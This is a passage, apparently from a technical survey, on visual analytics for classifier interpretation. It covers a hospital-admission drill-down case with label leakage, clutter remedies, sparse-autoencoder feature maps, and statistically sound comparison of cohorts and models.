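3. If no single removal changes the score, remove a medication at random and carry on. Afterwards, put back any that turned out to be unnecessary.
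4. The medications that are still missing at the end are the explanation.
5. If the prediction never flips, the patient's whole list becomes the explanation.

Suppose a patient received vancomycin, morphine and sodium chloride, and the score for admission is 0.80, with a threshold of 0.53. If removing vancomycin lowers the score to 0.45, and removing either of the others lowers it less, the explanation is "vancomycin". All patients with this explanation form a group, which has a name from the start, unlike SUBPLEX's clusters, which have none until the analyst interprets them.

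The method does not measure how much each medication mattered. If a patient received only one medication, the method always gives it as the explanation, whether or not removing it flips the prediction, because the method returns the whole list when no removal does. An explanation of "ibuprofen" may therefore mean that the classifier relied on ibuprofen, or only that the patient received nothing else. An interface that uses this method should separate patients whose prediction flipped from those whose prediction did not.

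### From outcomes to patient records

The interface has three linked panels. The outcome panel shows a histogram of the scores, a confusion matrix and the AUC. Clicking a histogram bar opens the feature panel for the patients in that range of scores. Each row in this panel represents a group of patients with the same explanation, and bars show the size of the group and the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions. A button at the end of the row opens the instance panel, a grid with patients down the side and medications across the top. Patients with identical medications, predictions and outcomes share a row, which shows how many there are.

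Blue means a predicted admission and orange a predicted discharge in all three panels, and hatching marks errors. The bars for actual outcomes are gray so that analysts don't mistake them for predictions. This is a good example of using the same colors across panels, although it works partly because there are only two classes.

The feature panel also shows an odds ratio for each group. It compares the odds of admission in the group with the odds among the other patients on the screen:

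odds ratio = (admitted in group / sent home in group) ÷ (admitted among the rest / sent home among the rest)

In the version of the list that Krause and colleagues show, the hospital had admitted 624 of 2,201 patients. The vancomycin group had 185 patients, of whom 136 were admitted and 49 were not. That leaves 488 admissions and 1,528 discharges among the rest, so the odds ratio is (136/49) / (488/1,528) = 8.7. The admission rates were 74% in the vancomycin group and 24% among the rest, so patients in the group were about three times as likely to be admitted, not 8.7 times.

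With *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for the four counts, the 95% interval is

exp( ln(odds ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) )

Applying these formulas to some of the other groups gives:

| Explanation | Usual purpose | Admissions | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furosemide | Heart failure | 36 of 44 | 12.0 | 5.5 to 26 |
| Vancomycin | Infection | 136 of 185 | 8.7 | 6.2 to 12.2 |
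| Sodium chloride | Fluids through a drip | 99 of 313 | 1.2 | 0.93 to 1.56 |
| Diatrizoate meglumine | Contrast for a scan | 31 of 103 | 1.1 | 0.71 to 1.7 |
| Ipratropium and albuterol | Lung disease | 7 of 25 | 0.98 | 0.41 to 2.4 |
| Ibuprofen | Pain | 13 of 231 | 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.23 |

The interface draws an interval in red if it includes 1, which means that the group's admission rate isn't clearly different from everyone else's. The doctor could also see that the clear results made medical sense. Vancomycin treats infections, which often require a hospital stay, while many patients who come in with pain turn out to have nothing serious.

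Sodium chloride was the most common explanation, and the classifier made many errors in this group. It predicted admission for some of these patients and discharge for others, even though they shared an explanation. The instance panel showed that the classifier predicted admission when patients had received other drugs as well, and discharge when they had received only sodium chloride. Doctors mostly use sodium chloride to support other treatment, so it is a weak indicator of how ill a patient is.

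The contrast agent was uninformative for a different reason. Doctors give it before a scan, then decide whether to admit the patient based on what the scan shows. In the instance panel, other medications seemed to separate the admitted patients from the rest, but Krause and colleagues warn that using this pattern would overfit the classifier to these particular patients. The classifier needed information from after the scan.

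Krause and colleagues also sorted the list to find the groups with odds ratios closest to 1. The 25 patients with ipratropium and albuterol ranked first, with an admission rate of 28%, the same as for everyone. These patients had received no other medication, so the classifier had no other information to use. The researchers conclude that admission in this group doesn't depend on the medication and that adding more patients would probably not change the rate. The interval is too wide to support this, because it includes odds less than half as high as other patients' and odds more than twice as high. The case for sodium chloride, with 313 patients, is much stronger.

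The list also includes only explanations shared by more than 20 patients, which appears to have removed 2,583 of the 4,784 test patients. This is a sensible way to get reliable odds ratios, but the classifier may be least reliable for the patients with unusual explanations. Krause and colleagues suggest that many long, rare explanations can be a sign of overfitting. The interface should show how many patients the list leaves out.

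Filters can also change the odds ratio of a group that stays in the list. If an analyst kept only the vancomycin and sodium chloride groups, the odds ratio for sodium chloride would fall from 1.2 to 0.17, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.25. Sodium chloride would then look like strong evidence that a patient will go home, although nothing about the 313 patients had changed. The interface's filter history would help here. Its top entry is the full dataset, each later entry shows how many patients remained after another filter, and clicking an entry returns to that point. Printing the comparison group next to the odds ratio would help even more.

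### Missing records and leaked answers

Because the medications alone left some groups ambiguous, the team collected new data that included each patient's final diagnosis. This dataset was much larger, with 154,580 patients, 1,709 medications and 15,422 diagnoses. The team first trained classifiers on the medications alone, for comparison with the old data. The neural network's test AUC dropped from 0.80 to 0.68.

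The outcome panel showed many patients with exactly the same score. Selecting that score led to a group of 62,776 patients, about half of the test set, who had no medication on record. The next-largest groups had only about 2,000 patients. The classifier predicted that all 62,776 patients would go home, but the hospital had admitted 11,394 of them.

Krause and colleagues suspected that the hospital's system had failed to record some of the medication. The admission rates support this. The hospital admitted 18% of the patients without recorded medication and 22% of the others, a much smaller difference than one would expect if the first group had really needed no medication. The original dataset had contained no patients without recorded medication, and when the team removed them from the new one, the best test AUC went back up to 0.80.

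This example is probably the paper's best argument for linked levels. The AUC revealed a problem but not its cause. The analyst needed a histogram to find the unusual score, a filter to find the patients who had it, and their explanation to see that their medication lists were empty.

Adding the diagnoses raised the test AUC to 0.88, but nearly all of the explanations in the feature panel now consisted of diagnoses, and some diagnoses predicted admission almost perfectly. For example, the hospital had admitted 290 of the 293 patients in the small bowel obstruction group. Doctors decide whether to admit a patient at about the time they make the final diagnosis, so the diagnosis largely revealed the outcome the classifier was meant to predict. Because of this problem, called label leakage, the classifier worked much like a lookup table of admission rates by diagnosis.

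The largest of the new groups had the diagnosis "Unspecified". It contained 2,619 patients, and the hospital had admitted 2,105 of them, or about 80%. The team found out that doctors had once been allowed to leave out the diagnosis if they admitted the patient, but never found out why the other 20% had gone home. The classifier had learned a pattern that came from this policy, which has since changed, so the pattern would be useless for new patients.

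The team decided that the medication-based classifier was more useful, despite its lower AUC, because it could let staff start preparing before the doctor's decision. A prediction that arrives with that decision saves no time, however accurate it is. The experts also now knew when to rely on the classifier. They could start preparing a bed for a patient on vancomycin, but wait for the doctor's decision if the patient had received a contrast agent.

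Whether this would work in practice depends on how serious the mistakes are. The classifier predicted admission for all 185 patients in the vancomycin group, so staff who acted on every prediction would have prepared 49 beds for patients who went home. Krause and colleagues didn't measure waiting times or compare their interface with another one, and both medical collaborators were co-authors. The study shows that people who helped design a drill-down can use it to find serious faults.

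The interface was only partly responsible for finding the leak. The team already knew that adding the diagnoses would move the prediction closer to the doctor's decision, and a simple table of when the hospital records each feature would have raised the same concern. The drill-down also showed that the diagnoses had displaced nearly all the medications, and it revealed the strange "Unspecified" group. Both checks take little effort compared with the consequences of putting the wrong classifier into use.

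Some of the discoveries were about the hospital, not the classifier. The collaborators noticed patients who had gone home even though their medication suggested a serious condition. These cases could reflect errors in the data or real problems with care, and only someone with access to the full patient record can tell which.

### Newer interfaces and guidance from language models

Krause and colleagues' interface handles only two classes and yes-or-no features whose meanings people understand. Later tools, such as SAEfarer, apply the same kind of drill-down to more difficult data.

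The basic operations are now common. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) examined 184 systems from the past decade of IEEE VIS, the main visualization conference. Users could select items in 90% of them, call up details in 66% and filter in 59%. These percentages measure how often designers included each operation, so they don't show whether the operations help.

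Xing and colleagues also looked at what users did with their findings. In 60% of the papers, users changed the data, the model or something else from within the system. In another 12.5%, they made changes outside it, as the hospital team did when it collected new data. About 15% of the papers reported no action, and many of those described systems for explaining models. These results are a good reason to let analysts export a selection, since the person who has to correct 30 labels may never open the interface.

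People can also interact with these systems by typing prompts. Xing and colleagues found typed prompts mostly in systems for language tasks, where people often reword a prompt to get better output from the model they are studying. A language model built into the interface can also summarize the cases an analyst has selected or suggest which chart to open next. This could save a lot of time when there are hundreds of groups, but a summary could get the direction of an effect wrong, as one of the explanations in Pratama and Tseng's loan system did.

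A correct summary can mislead if it leaves out a comparison. For example, a language model might write that most patients in the sodium chloride group went home. That is true of 68% of them, but also of 72% of all the patients on the list, so sodium chloride is no sign that a patient will go home. The software should calculate the numbers itself, including the group's size and the rate in the comparison group, and use the language model only for the wording. Each statement in the summary should link to the cases it describes, so that an analyst can check it with one click.

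When the interface suggests the next chart, it should show how many groups the model searched, because the most striking of 500 groups may be due to chance. If the analyst accepts a suggestion, its filters should appear in the history like any others, so that the analyst can see which cases are left and undo the step.

It may be better to show the summary after the analyst has looked at some of the cases, as with DECODE's machine-written descriptions. Hiding the summary behind a button takes almost no effort.

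## Keeping the views readable as data grow

The hospital team found 62,776 patients with the same score because a histogram counted them. In a scatterplot with one dot per patient, all of them would have landed on the same spot and looked like one person. This is a form of clutter, the state in which more marks, or badly organized ones, make a display harder to read. Clutter has several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another:

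- **Overlapping marks** hide each other. Ellis and Dix (2006), in *The plot, the clutter, the sampling and its lens*, measure clutter by how much the plotted points cover one another.
- **Too many rows or classes** leave no room for each. A confusion matrix for 150 classes has 22,500 cells, and on a screen 1,000 pixels high each cell is less than 7 pixels tall.
- **Too many colors** look alike. Schilcher, Waldert and colleagues (2025), in *Clusters in Focus*, put the limit for telling clusters apart at about ten.
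- **Too many panels** force the analyst to remember one chart while reading another.

### A beeswarm with five million dots

A beeswarm plot of 50 features and 100,000 cases has 5 million dots. On a screen 1,000 pixels high, each feature gets a row at most 20 pixels high. If the plot is also 1,000 pixels wide, each row has 20,000 pixels for 100,000 dots, so even single-pixel dots spread perfectly evenly would lie five deep. Dots that people can see comfortably are about 4 pixels across, and a row has room for only 5 × 250 = 1,250 of those, or one for every 80 cases.

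In real data, feature contributions cluster, often near zero. If half of 100,000 cases fall within a strip 40 pixels wide, and each dot is 4 pixels across, the strip has room for ten columns of 5,000 dots, each 20,000 pixels high. The software has to cut off or compress these columns, so the analyst can no longer judge how many cases they contain.

The colors become unreliable too, because dots drawn later cover earlier ones. If the file is in date order, the row mostly shows the feature values of the most recent patients. Drawing the dots in random order avoids this, because the visible dots are then roughly a random sample of the cases at each spot.

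Outliers are easier to see than cases in the middle, but they look more common than they are. A single case far to the right still has its own dot, which takes up as much space as 80 cases elsewhere. Limiting the plot to ten features makes the labels readable and gives each row 100 pixels, but there are still 16 cases for every position.

### What each remedy loses

*A Taxonomy of Clutter Reduction for Information Visualisation* (Ellis and Dix, 2007) classifies ways to reduce clutter in a display. Ellis writes in a thesis that designers can use the taxonomy's criteria to critique an existing display or think of a new one. For interpreting a classifier, the most useful criterion is probably which information disappears from the display.

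| Remedy | Helps most with | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Overlapping dots | Small groups and rare cases |
| Transparency | Moderate overlap | Isolated dots, which become faint |
| Binning into bars or hexagons | Heavy overlap | Single cases |
| Hierarchical aggregation | Thousands of items at several levels of detail | Differences within a group |
| Filtering | A question about a known subset | Everything outside the subset |
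| Reordering | Matrices and long lists | Fixed positions, which help people find things again |
| Showing only the top items | Too many rows | Features that are rare but decisive |

To decide how much to sample, it helps to estimate how many dots would be visible. If *n* dots land at random on a grid with *m* positions, the visible share is about

(m / n) × (1 − e^(−n/m))

A dependence plot 500 pixels square has 15,625 separate positions for dots 4 pixels wide. About 97% of 1,000 dots would be visible, 74% of 10,000 and 16% of 100,000. Real data are less evenly spread, so fewer dots would be visible. Ellis and Dix (2006) estimate a scatterplot's density by counting the data items at each point. This gets harder when the dots are larger than a pixel and overlap only partly.

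The software can also choose the sampling rate. Ellis and Dix did this for a sampling lens, a movable window that thins out only the dots beneath it. The software has to update the rate continually as the lens moves, so it has to estimate overlap quickly. Ellis and Dix found that the crudest and fastest estimate was nearly as good as a complete measurement.

A random sample of 1,000 from 100,000 cases would make most beeswarm rows fairly readable. But it has about a 60% chance of including no one from a group of 50, and a 95% chance of missing all the outliers if there are five. A better design keeps every extreme case, samples the rest and prints the number of each on the chart. Counts and averages should still come from the full data.

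Making dots transparent keeps every case in the plot but distinguishes densities only over a narrow range. If each dot has opacity α, a stack of *k* dots has opacity 1 − (1 − α)^k. With α at 10%, 5 dots reach 41% and 20 dots reach 88%, but beyond about 50 everything looks solid. Lowering α to 1% separates 80 dots from 500 but makes a single dot almost invisible. Overlapping colors also blend, so in a beeswarm, a mixture of high values in red and low values in blue can turn purple and look like a crowd of medium values.

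Binning replaces dots with counts, so it works for any number of cases, but small groups can still vanish. If the tallest bar in a 20-pixel row stands for 5,000 cases, each pixel stands for 250, and a separate group of 50 would be a fifth of a pixel high. Drawing individual dots wherever a bin has only a few cases keeps them visible. For hexagons, whose color shows the count, a logarithmic color scale helps small groups stand out.

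Hierarchical aggregation sorts items into nested groups and draws one mark per group at the level the analyst chooses. *Hierarchical Aggregation for Information Visualization* (Elmqvist and Fekete, 2010) gives a general model for this, with examples for scatterplots and network diagrams. The analyst can open a group to see its members and then close it again. According to a design pattern in the University of New Hampshire's *VTDP*, the closed mark needs "information scent" (visual cues to what it contains). Positive and negative contributions cancel out in a mean, so the mark should also show the spread and the number of cases.

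### Maps of thousands of features

With sparse autoencoders, the number of features grows as well as the number of cases. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface for exploring the features of language models in general, not just classifiers. It covers autoencoders for the 26 layers of a version of Gemma 2, Google's open language model, and each autoencoder has 16,384 features.

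ConceptViz starts with a short machine-written description of each feature. It converts each description into an embedding of 3,072 numbers, which the projection method UMAP reduces to two map coordinates, so that features with similar descriptions land close together. The map groups the features into hexagons and shows typical words at the center of each cluster. As the analyst zooms in, the number of clusters rises from 10 to 30 and then to 90, and the average cluster shrinks from about 1,600 features to about 180.

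To color 90 clusters, ConceptViz gives each of the 10 large clusters its own hue and gives the smaller clusters inside it similar hues with different lightness. An analyst who zooms in on a green region therefore still sees shades of green. Labels have to identify the individual clusters, because 90 shades are too many to match to a legend.

Twelve computer science students who already knew something about sparse autoencoders tried the tool. They gave the map an average rating of 4.5 out of 5 for helping them understand how the features were distributed. One wanted smoother color transitions, and another found that features relevant to a search weren't always well separated from the rest. Li and colleagues didn't compare the map with a simpler list or report how accurate the students' answers were, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the hexagons helped.

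The map also depends on accurate descriptions. In one demonstration, a user opened a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics", but it was also strongly active in a text about a manufacturing plant. The map can't show this mismatch. A second chart ranks excerpts by how active the feature is and by how well they match the description, so an excerpt with high activation and a poor match stands out.

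Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, question whether it makes sense to draw every feature, since many are of low quality or mix unrelated concepts. Their tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, covers about 65,000 features per layer. The analyst loads a list of concepts, for example 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, and by default the tool shows only the features whose descriptions have a similarity above 0.5 with at least one concept.

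It draws these features with UMAP and also as a network of grouped nodes:

1. Choose some features as centers and draw a ball of the same radius around each, so that every feature is inside at least one ball.
2. Turn each ball into a node, and connect two nodes if their balls share a feature.
3. If a node contains more than five features, shrink the radius by 10% and start again. The analyst can change this limit.

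With five features per node, a full layer would still need at least 13,000 nodes, so most of the reduction in clutter comes from the filter. Grouping can also keep related features together when UMAP separates them in reducing thousands of dimensions to two. In one example, UMAP misrepresented the distance between two features about music albums that were nearest neighbors in the original data, but the network put them in the same node. Another node, on the border between food and animals, contained features for sugar, honey and bees.

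The filter hides any feature whose concept is not on the list, along with any whose description is wrong. This is acceptable for an analyst with a specific question, but it would also hide a classifier's unexpected shortcuts, because nobody would think to list them. Showing the number of hidden features and a random few of them would be an easy safeguard. Yan and colleagues present their own examples but no user study.

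### Many labels and tangled lines

*Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues, 2024) presents SemLa, a tool for classifiers with many similar classes. One of the paper's datasets has bank customers' questions in 77 classes, with 40 test questions in each. A confusion matrix would have 5,852 cells for errors, nearly all of them empty or close to it. SemLa instead lists the confused pairs in a table that the analyst can sort by frequency or by either class.

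The most frequent error, made three times, was to mistake questions about getting a spare card for questions about the charge for topping up by card. Sorting brings such pairs to the top of the table, but with 5,852 possible pairs, one with three errors could easily rank first by chance. A well-ordered matrix can also show blocks of classes that the classifier mixes up, which the table doesn't.

SemLa's map of the texts has too many classes to give each its own color, so each cluster of similar classes shares one. Different shapes distinguish the classes only when the analyst zooms in. This is a sensible compromise, but classifiers often confuse similar classes, and an error between two classes in the same cluster doesn't change the color of the dot.

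SemLa also prints words on top of the dots in the map. It shows a word only if it is frequent enough and occurs within a small enough area, and places it at the center of that area. With a minimum of 20 occurrences, "card" appeared where the two confused classes overlapped. When the minimum was lowered to 5, "add" and "extra" also appeared, which suggested another reason the classes were close together.

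On a dataset with 150 classes, the classifier most often confused questions about vaccines with requests to cancel a reservation. The misclassified texts all mentioned Cuba. None of the actual cancellation requests did, but they mentioned Spain, Mexico and other countries, so the link appeared only when SemLa grouped words into concepts such as "a country". Filtering words by frequency alone would have removed this link.

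Reordering is the least drastic way to make a crowded matrix readable because it removes nothing. Schilcher and colleagues use it for a matrix that compares clusters of patients formed from different pairs of features. On voice recordings for Parkinson's disease, alphabetical order would scatter the cells for measurements that picked out much the same patients, but placing similar features next to each other gathered those cells into a visible block.

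In *CellPrism*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a case where reordering wasn't enough. Their tool is for drug discovery, not classification. A model predicts how altering some genes changes the activity of others in several types of cell, and SHAP estimates how much each altered gene contributes to the prediction. An early design drew each combination of altered genes as a small leaf-shaped chart. Lines connected the names of the observed genes, listed in a fixed order, to their values, and became badly tangled as the number of genes grew.

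If *k* straight lines connect two lists in unrelated orders, they cross k(k − 1)/4 times on average, so 10 lines have about 22 crossings and 40 have 390. To reduce the tangling, Shi and colleagues sorted the genes by the size of their change, but this made it hard to compare the same gene across cells. They had also merged the contributions into a single colored ring, which was too coarse to show what each altered gene did in each cell.

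They abandoned the design for a radar chart with one axis per cell. A line joins the values for the same gene across the axes, and all the lines have the same color because the experts cared more about the overall shape than about individual genes. Each combination appears as a dot until the analyst zooms in to see its chart. Selecting a cluster in a table fades the other dots without removing them. Three experts who hadn't helped to design the tool liked the radar chart, but nobody timed them or checked their answers against the old design. Even so, designers can sort freely in a chart that people read on its own, but they should keep the order fixed in charts that people compare.

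### Keeping the display fast

A readable chart can still be too slow to use. Schilcher and colleagues' dashboard draws every data point in the web browser and may stop responding when a dataset exceeds several megabytes. At four bytes per number, the contributions for 50 features and 100,000 cases take about 20 megabytes. Histograms with 200 bars per feature need only 10,000 counts, or about 40 kilobytes, so the server should compute the histograms and send only those counts.

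ConceptViz divides the work in a similar way. It calculates the projection in advance, and this step takes the most computation as the number of features grows. In Li and colleagues' tests, searching and drawing remained responsive with up to a million features.

Precomputing is harder, however, when the data change or the analyst applies filters. Bikakis, Papastefanatos and colleagues (2015), in *A Hierarchical Aggregation Framework for Efficient Multilevel Visual Exploration and Analysis*, criticize most traditional systems for handling only static data prepared in advance. Even with static data, filters increase the number of counts the server needs. If each of the 50 features has 10 bins, showing how any feature is distributed after the analyst selects a bin of any other takes counts for 1,225 pairs of features, or 122,500 numbers. Allowing two selections at once takes counts for 19,600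 triples, or 19.6 million numbers, almost four times as many as the original contributions.

It therefore makes sense to compute the contributions, the projection and the results of the first click in advance, and deeper selections on demand. If a deeper selection takes too long, the interface can immediately show an estimate from a sample, labeled as provisional, and replace it when the full count is ready.

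### How visual complexity affects readers

Counting pixels shows whether marks fit on a screen, but not whether people can take them in. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tested this with generalized additive models, which make a prediction by adding up one curve per feature:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Their model predicted house prices, so there were no classes, but analysts read its curves much like dependence plots. Abdul and colleagues split each curve into "visual chunks" at its peaks and troughs, so a curve with three turning points has four chunks. They then asked 305 people to study and memorize one of 27 layouts, with 4, 8 or 12 features, and related the logarithm of the reading time to what was on the page:

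log(time) = 0.385 × curved graphs − 0.073 × chunks in them + 0.071 × straight-line graphs + 0.049 × bars + other terms

More graphs took longer to read, and a straight-line relationship took less time to read as a bar than as a separate graph. The equation for reading time has an odd minus sign, which implies that extra bends save time. The number of chunks was mostly fixed for a given number of curved graphs, so the study could hardly separate their effects. The equation explained only 34% of the variation in reading time. The study is decent evidence against adding graphs, but it provides little evidence about bends.

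In a second experiment, 398 people each studied one of three versions: bars only, curves only, or a few smoothed curves with bars for the rest. People read the mixed version faster than the curves and remembered it better, and it did about as well as the bars on both measures. But when people could look at the charts again and had to work out how a change in one feature would affect the price, their errors were smallest with the curves and largest with the bars. One participant complained that the bars left "a large portion of the math" to the reader.

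The three groups didn't differ in how much effort they reported, so asking users whether a chart is tiring may not reveal that it slows them down. Only about one in five people who started the survey passed its chart-reading test and took part, so other users would probably struggle more with all three versions.

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, looked at bends in single curves. After a test of chart reading, 57 people rated the mental effort of reading curves on a scale from 1 to 9. There were 144 curves from 20 real datasets, without labels or context, and at least 12 people rated each one. The number of kinks, meaning peaks plus troughs, explained 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings:

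effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + kinks)

The formula predicts an effort of 3.9 for a curve with 4 kinks and 7.1 for one with 50. A second kink adds 0.56, but a twelfth adds only 0.11. The 86.4% is for the same curves that Kruschel and colleagues used to fit the formula, and it is based on average ratings, which hide the differences between people. When participants chose the harder of two curves, the formula matched their choice 75% of the time, contradicted it 16% of the time and gave a tie in the rest. The average ratings matched 80% of the choices, so the formula's 75% is close to the best one could expect.

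These ratings measure effort rather than understanding, but in a preliminary analysis, more people misread values from the curves that the formula rated as harder. This is a good reason to smooth a jagged curve before showing it, but smoothing can erase a real finding, such as the dip that exposed the filled-in glucose results. An interface could show the smoothed curve by default and let the analyst switch to the original.

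### Checking that small groups survive

A designer can find out what a chart hides by planting something in the data and looking for it. For the 50 features and 100,000 cases, the procedure might go like this:

1. **Estimate the number of marks.** Multiply the features by the cases, and compare the result with the number of positions on the screen. For dots scattered at random, about 90% stay visible if there are five positions per dot. Here there are 80 dots per position.
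2. **Choose the reduction.** Histograms with 200 bars each would show the bulk of the cases. Adding separate dots for the 20 most extreme cases at either end gives 240 marks per feature, or 12,000 in all.
3. **Plant some cases in a copy of the data.** Give five cases an extreme contribution from one feature. Give 50 others a contribution of +0.30 from a second feature, in a range where few other cases lie. Hide another 50 in the middle of a crowded range.
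4. **Ask someone who doesn't know what is there to look for anything unusual.** Include some copies with nothing planted, to see how often people report a pattern that doesn't exist.
5. **Repeat with other features, positions and group sizes,** and again whenever the data have grown a lot.

The five outliers should be easy to find because they have their own dots. The 50 cases at +0.30 may not show in the first version, since their bar could be less than a pixel high. A minimum bar height of one pixel would make them visible.

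The 50 cases in the crowded range will stay hidden however the designer changes that row. They can become visible only if they differ from their neighbors in some other way, such as their error rate or their contributions from a second feature. The interface would then need a filter, clustering or an automatic search to find them. If the test shows that groups below a certain size usually go unnoticed, the designer should print that size next to the chart.

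## Comparing cohorts, classes and models without false findings

An analyst who has found a group usually wants to know how it differs from the others, for example whether the classifier makes more mistakes for self-employed applicants. The analyst may also want to know which classes the classifier confuses most often, or whether retraining helped. These comparisons can mislead even when every number in a chart is right, because the groups differ in size or makeup, or because the analyst looked at so many charts that one was bound to stand out by chance.

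### Side by side, overlaid or subtracted

*Visual comparison for information visualization* (Gleicher, Albers and colleagues, 2011) surveyed tools for comparing data and found that all of them combined three building blocks. To compare a classifier's scores for online and branch applicants, for example, a lender's interface can put two histograms next to each other (juxtaposition), draw both on the same axes (superposition), or draw a single bar per bin for the online share minus the branch share (explicit encoding).

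| Layout | Good for | What goes wrong with more groups |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | Seeing the shape of each group | Readers have to remember one panel while looking at another, and the panels shrink |
| Overlaid | Small differences between two groups | Marks hide each other, often from the third histogram or the sixth line |
| Difference drawn directly | Finding where two groups differ, and by how much | The number of pairs grows quickly: 3 for 3 groups, 28 for 8 and 190 for 20 |

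Recent tools still use these layouts: XALIGN's heatmaps are side by side, VibE's histograms are overlaid, and SAEfarer can color its charts by difference.

The table's limits for overlaid charts are rules of thumb. In *Considerations for Visualizing Comparison*, a 2018 follow-up, Gleicher observes that many designs for comparing two items don't work for three, and that general guidelines for choosing a layout have been elusive. There is little evidence to base such guidelines on, since only 15 of the 127 papers on the three layouts reviewed in *Comparative Layouts Revisited* included quantitative user studies.

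With eight cohorts, it usually works best to give each cohort a small panel that shows its histogram in color over a gray reference histogram. The analyst then makes 8 comparisons with the reference instead of 28 between pairs of cohorts, and each panel needs only two colors. Gleicher describes a similar solution for overlaid time series, which become "spaghetti" when there are too many. If the panels start with the most unusual cohort, the analyst can stop before reaching the last one.

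The choice of reference group affects how much a cohort seems to differ. Suppose 40% of applicants are self-employed, and the classifier is wrong for 30% of them and 10% of everyone else. The overall error rate is then 18%, so the rate for the self-employed is 12 percentage points above the overall rate but 20 points above the rate for other applicants. The first difference is smaller because the overall rate includes the self-employed. This hardly matters for a cohort with 1% of the data, but for large cohorts "everyone else" is the better reference.

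The interface should also print both rates next to each difference bar, because +5 points could mean a rise from 1% to 6% or from 60% to 65%.

### Common baselines and group sizes

Panels being compared need the same axes and bins, and contributions also need the same baseline. Suppose the average score is 0.50 for online applicants, 0.20 for branch applicants and 0.30 for a reference population. If the reference population is the baseline, the contributions add up to +0.20 for the average online applicant and −0.10 for the average branch applicant, which accounts for the whole 0.30 gap. If the software instead computes a separate baseline for each cohort, both totals are zero and the gap disappears from the chart. Separate baselines are useful for studying variation within a cohort, but they can't explain why two cohorts differ.

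Two classifiers may also differ in how widely their scores spread. If one rarely goes above 0.7 and the other often reaches 0.95, the second will tend to have longer bars even if both rely on the same features. Dividing each feature's mean absolute contribution by the classifier's total makes the two rankings easier to compare, but it hides the difference in spread.

Group size matters for confusion matrices too. Suppose a test set has 1,000 World articles and 100 Sports articles. The classifier labels 60 of the World articles as Sports and 20 of the Sports articles as World.

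| What the cell shows | World labeled as Sports | Sports labeled as World |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 60 | 20 |
| Share of the true class | 6% | 20% |
| Share of the predicted class | 43% | 2% |

A Sports article is more than three times as likely as a World article to get the wrong label, even though the classifier mislabels more World articles in total. Nearly half of the articles labeled Sports don't belong there. *Neo* (Görtler, Hohman and colleagues, 2021) describes an interface that lets analysts switch between such normalizations. It also handles classes with subclasses and models that predict several labels at once. The heading should name the denominator for whichever version is on the screen.

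### Comparing many classes

*Squares* (Ren, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) shows the scores behind each error, as the histograms of Alsallakh and colleagues do, but case by case. Each class has a column of small boxes, one for each case, placed vertically by the classifier's score. Solid boxes are correct predictions, striped boxes are false positives and outlined boxes are false negatives. All the columns share one scale, so a class whose correct predictions have low scores stands out even if it has few errors. Clicking on a box brings up the case.

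In a controlled study, practitioners assessed a classifier's performance significantly faster and more accurately with Squares than with a confusion matrix. This is better evidence than most such tools have, but it concerns reading performance from a chart, which is easier than finding out why a classifier makes mistakes.

### Comparing several classifiers

Two classifiers with the same accuracy may get different cases right. Gleicher distinguishes between summarizing items before comparing them and comparing them before summarizing the differences. If each of two classifiers is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, summarizing first gives a difference of zero. Comparing them case by case could show that they disagree on anywhere from 0 to 200 cases.

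*Boxer* (Gleicher, Barve and colleagues, 2020) describes an interface for comparing classifiers case by case. Each bar or matrix cell represents a set of cases, and when an analyst clicks on one, the others show how many of those cases they contain. The analyst can make two selections at once, shown in cyan and magenta, and combine them, for example to find the cases that both classifiers got wrong. Gleicher and colleagues limited the selections to two because more would add clutter and require more colors.

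In one example, a classifier sorted 554 early modern plays into four genres. The test for which features mattered was to change one feature at a time slightly and run the classifier again. Changing *PersonProperty* left the accuracy about the same, but the classifier was now right on 20% of the plays it had previously got wrong, so it must have got others wrong that it had previously got right. The accuracy alone would normally suggest that the classifier hardly used this feature.

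Another example used data on 6,172 people from Broward County, Florida, to compare classifiers that predicted whether someone would commit another crime within two years. One classifier, C3, beat two others on every overall metric, and its accuracy was similar for African-American and Caucasian people. However, it had high recall (it caught most of those who reoffended) but low precision (many of the people it flagged did not reoffend) for African-American people, and low recall but high precision for Caucasian people.

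Made-up numbers show how this can happen. In each of two groups, 40 out of 100 people reoffend:

| | Flagged, reoffended | Flagged, did not | Missed | Correctly cleared | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 38 | 28 | 2 | 32 | 70% | 58% | 95% |
| Group 2 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 70% | 100% | 25% |

Gleicher and colleagues also intersected two selections and found that C3 had a recall of zero for African-American women. This could be a serious fault, but the test set had only about 1,230 people, and few of them may have been African-American women who reoffended.

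Boxer can also divide the number of errors in each group by the group's size. This helped in examining a classifier that judged whether documents dated from before or after 1642, because the number of documents varied by period and made raw error counts hard to interpret. The error rates were highest close to 1642, where one would expect the language on either side to be most alike. The classifier did better on short documents than on others, so their over-representation in those years probably did not cause the higher error rates.

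Boxer has handled experiments with up to a dozen classifiers, a dozen classes and tens of thousands of cases, though it slows down at that size. The evidence for it comes from worked examples like these, not a user study.

Counting disagreements also gives a better test of whether one classifier is more accurate. Suppose classifier A makes 100 errors on 1,000 cases and classifier B makes 85:

| | Mostly the same errors | Mostly different errors |
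|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 80 | 30 |
| Only A wrong | 20 | 70 |
| Only B wrong | 5 | 55 |
| p-value | 0.004 | 0.21 |

McNemar's test uses only the cases that exactly one of the two classifiers gets right, and treats each like a coin toss. Its p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if neither classifier were better. A split of 20 to 5 would rarely happen by luck, but a split of 70 to 55 easily could. The two accuracy figures are the same in both columns, so they don't show this difference.

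### Learning where two models differ

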